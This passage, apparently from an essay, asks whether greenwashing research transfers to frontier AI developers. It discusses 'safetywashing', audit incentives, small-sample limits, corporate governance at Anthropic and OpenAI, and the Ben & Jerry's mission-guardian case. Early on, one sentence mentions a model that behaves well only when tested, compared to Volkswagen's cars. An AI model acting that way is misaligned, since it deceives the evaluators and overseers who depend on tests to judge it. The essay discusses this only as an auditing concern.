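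A developer could respond to an audit by improving its conduct or by promising less. If auditors check a developer against its own safety framework, the easiest way to pass is to make the framework vaguer. A researcher who measured only the gap between promises and conduct would count this as an improvement, though the models would be no safer.

An auditor who can run new tests would have a better chance of catching a model that behaves well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did, than an auditor who only reads the developer's own test results.

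The effects of the accord and the Illinois law will be hard to measure. All five developers signed the accord on the same day, so there is no similar group of non-signers to compare them with. If the Illinois law exempts smaller developers, researchers could compare companies just above and below the threshold, but there may be only one or two on each side.

### Whether the findings transfer

The most obvious objection to applying greenwashing research to frontier AI developers is that there are so few of them. With five companies, a characteristic would need a correlation of about 0.88 with cosmetic claims to be statistically significant, and there are more characteristics to test than companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also have rare legal forms. Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier company with guardians like theirs, so an average across thousands of ordinary companies may not apply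 to them.

There is also no agreed measure of AI safety. Greenwashing researchers disagree about ratings, but they can check them against tons of pollution. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test of Anthropic's public purpose to come when pursuing it is costly, according to HeadTopics. Even then, outsiders would have to judge whether a delayed model had been dangerous without seeing what would have happened if the company had released it.

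Another objection is that AI developers' leaders say they are sincerely worried. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, whereas oil companies were not founded out of concern about pollution. An article on LexBlog argues that leaders' conviction can matter more than corporate structure. In the dispute with the US Defense Department in February 2026, Anthropic visibly resisted the government's demands, while OpenAI, which had the more elaborate governance, did not. If so, a regression on boards and votes would miss the main cause. However, this is one dispute involving two companies with different commercial interests, and a leader's conviction is hard to observe except through the conduct it is supposed to explain.

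A chief executive's sincerity would not rule out cosmetic claims, since the company can still fail to keep promises the executive meant. Kreps argues that Silicon Valley leaders who sincerely believe their work benefits humanity may not ask how to measure that benefit.

The findings might apply to frontier AI developers because the incentives are similar. Publishing a safety framework costs little, delaying a profitable model costs a lot, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developer has followed the framework. Competition makes it more expensive to act alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but to slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. This is much like a manufacturer refusing to install expensive pollution equipment until its competitors do.

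Critics of AI developers use the word "safetywashing", modelled on greenwashing, for safety claims that are mostly for show. Fried and Reiter make a more detailed comparison with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the agreement with the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value within months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent.

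Fried and Reiter conclude that mission guardians can harm investors and defeat their own purpose, and they see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Altman. The Ben & Jerry's directors acted on the mission at great cost, so they were not greenwashing. But after Unilever overrode them, the brand kept its reputation as a company with a protected mission. A developer could end up in the same position if it kept citing a trust or a foundation as proof of its commitment to safety after investors, founders or employees had shown that they could defeat that body.
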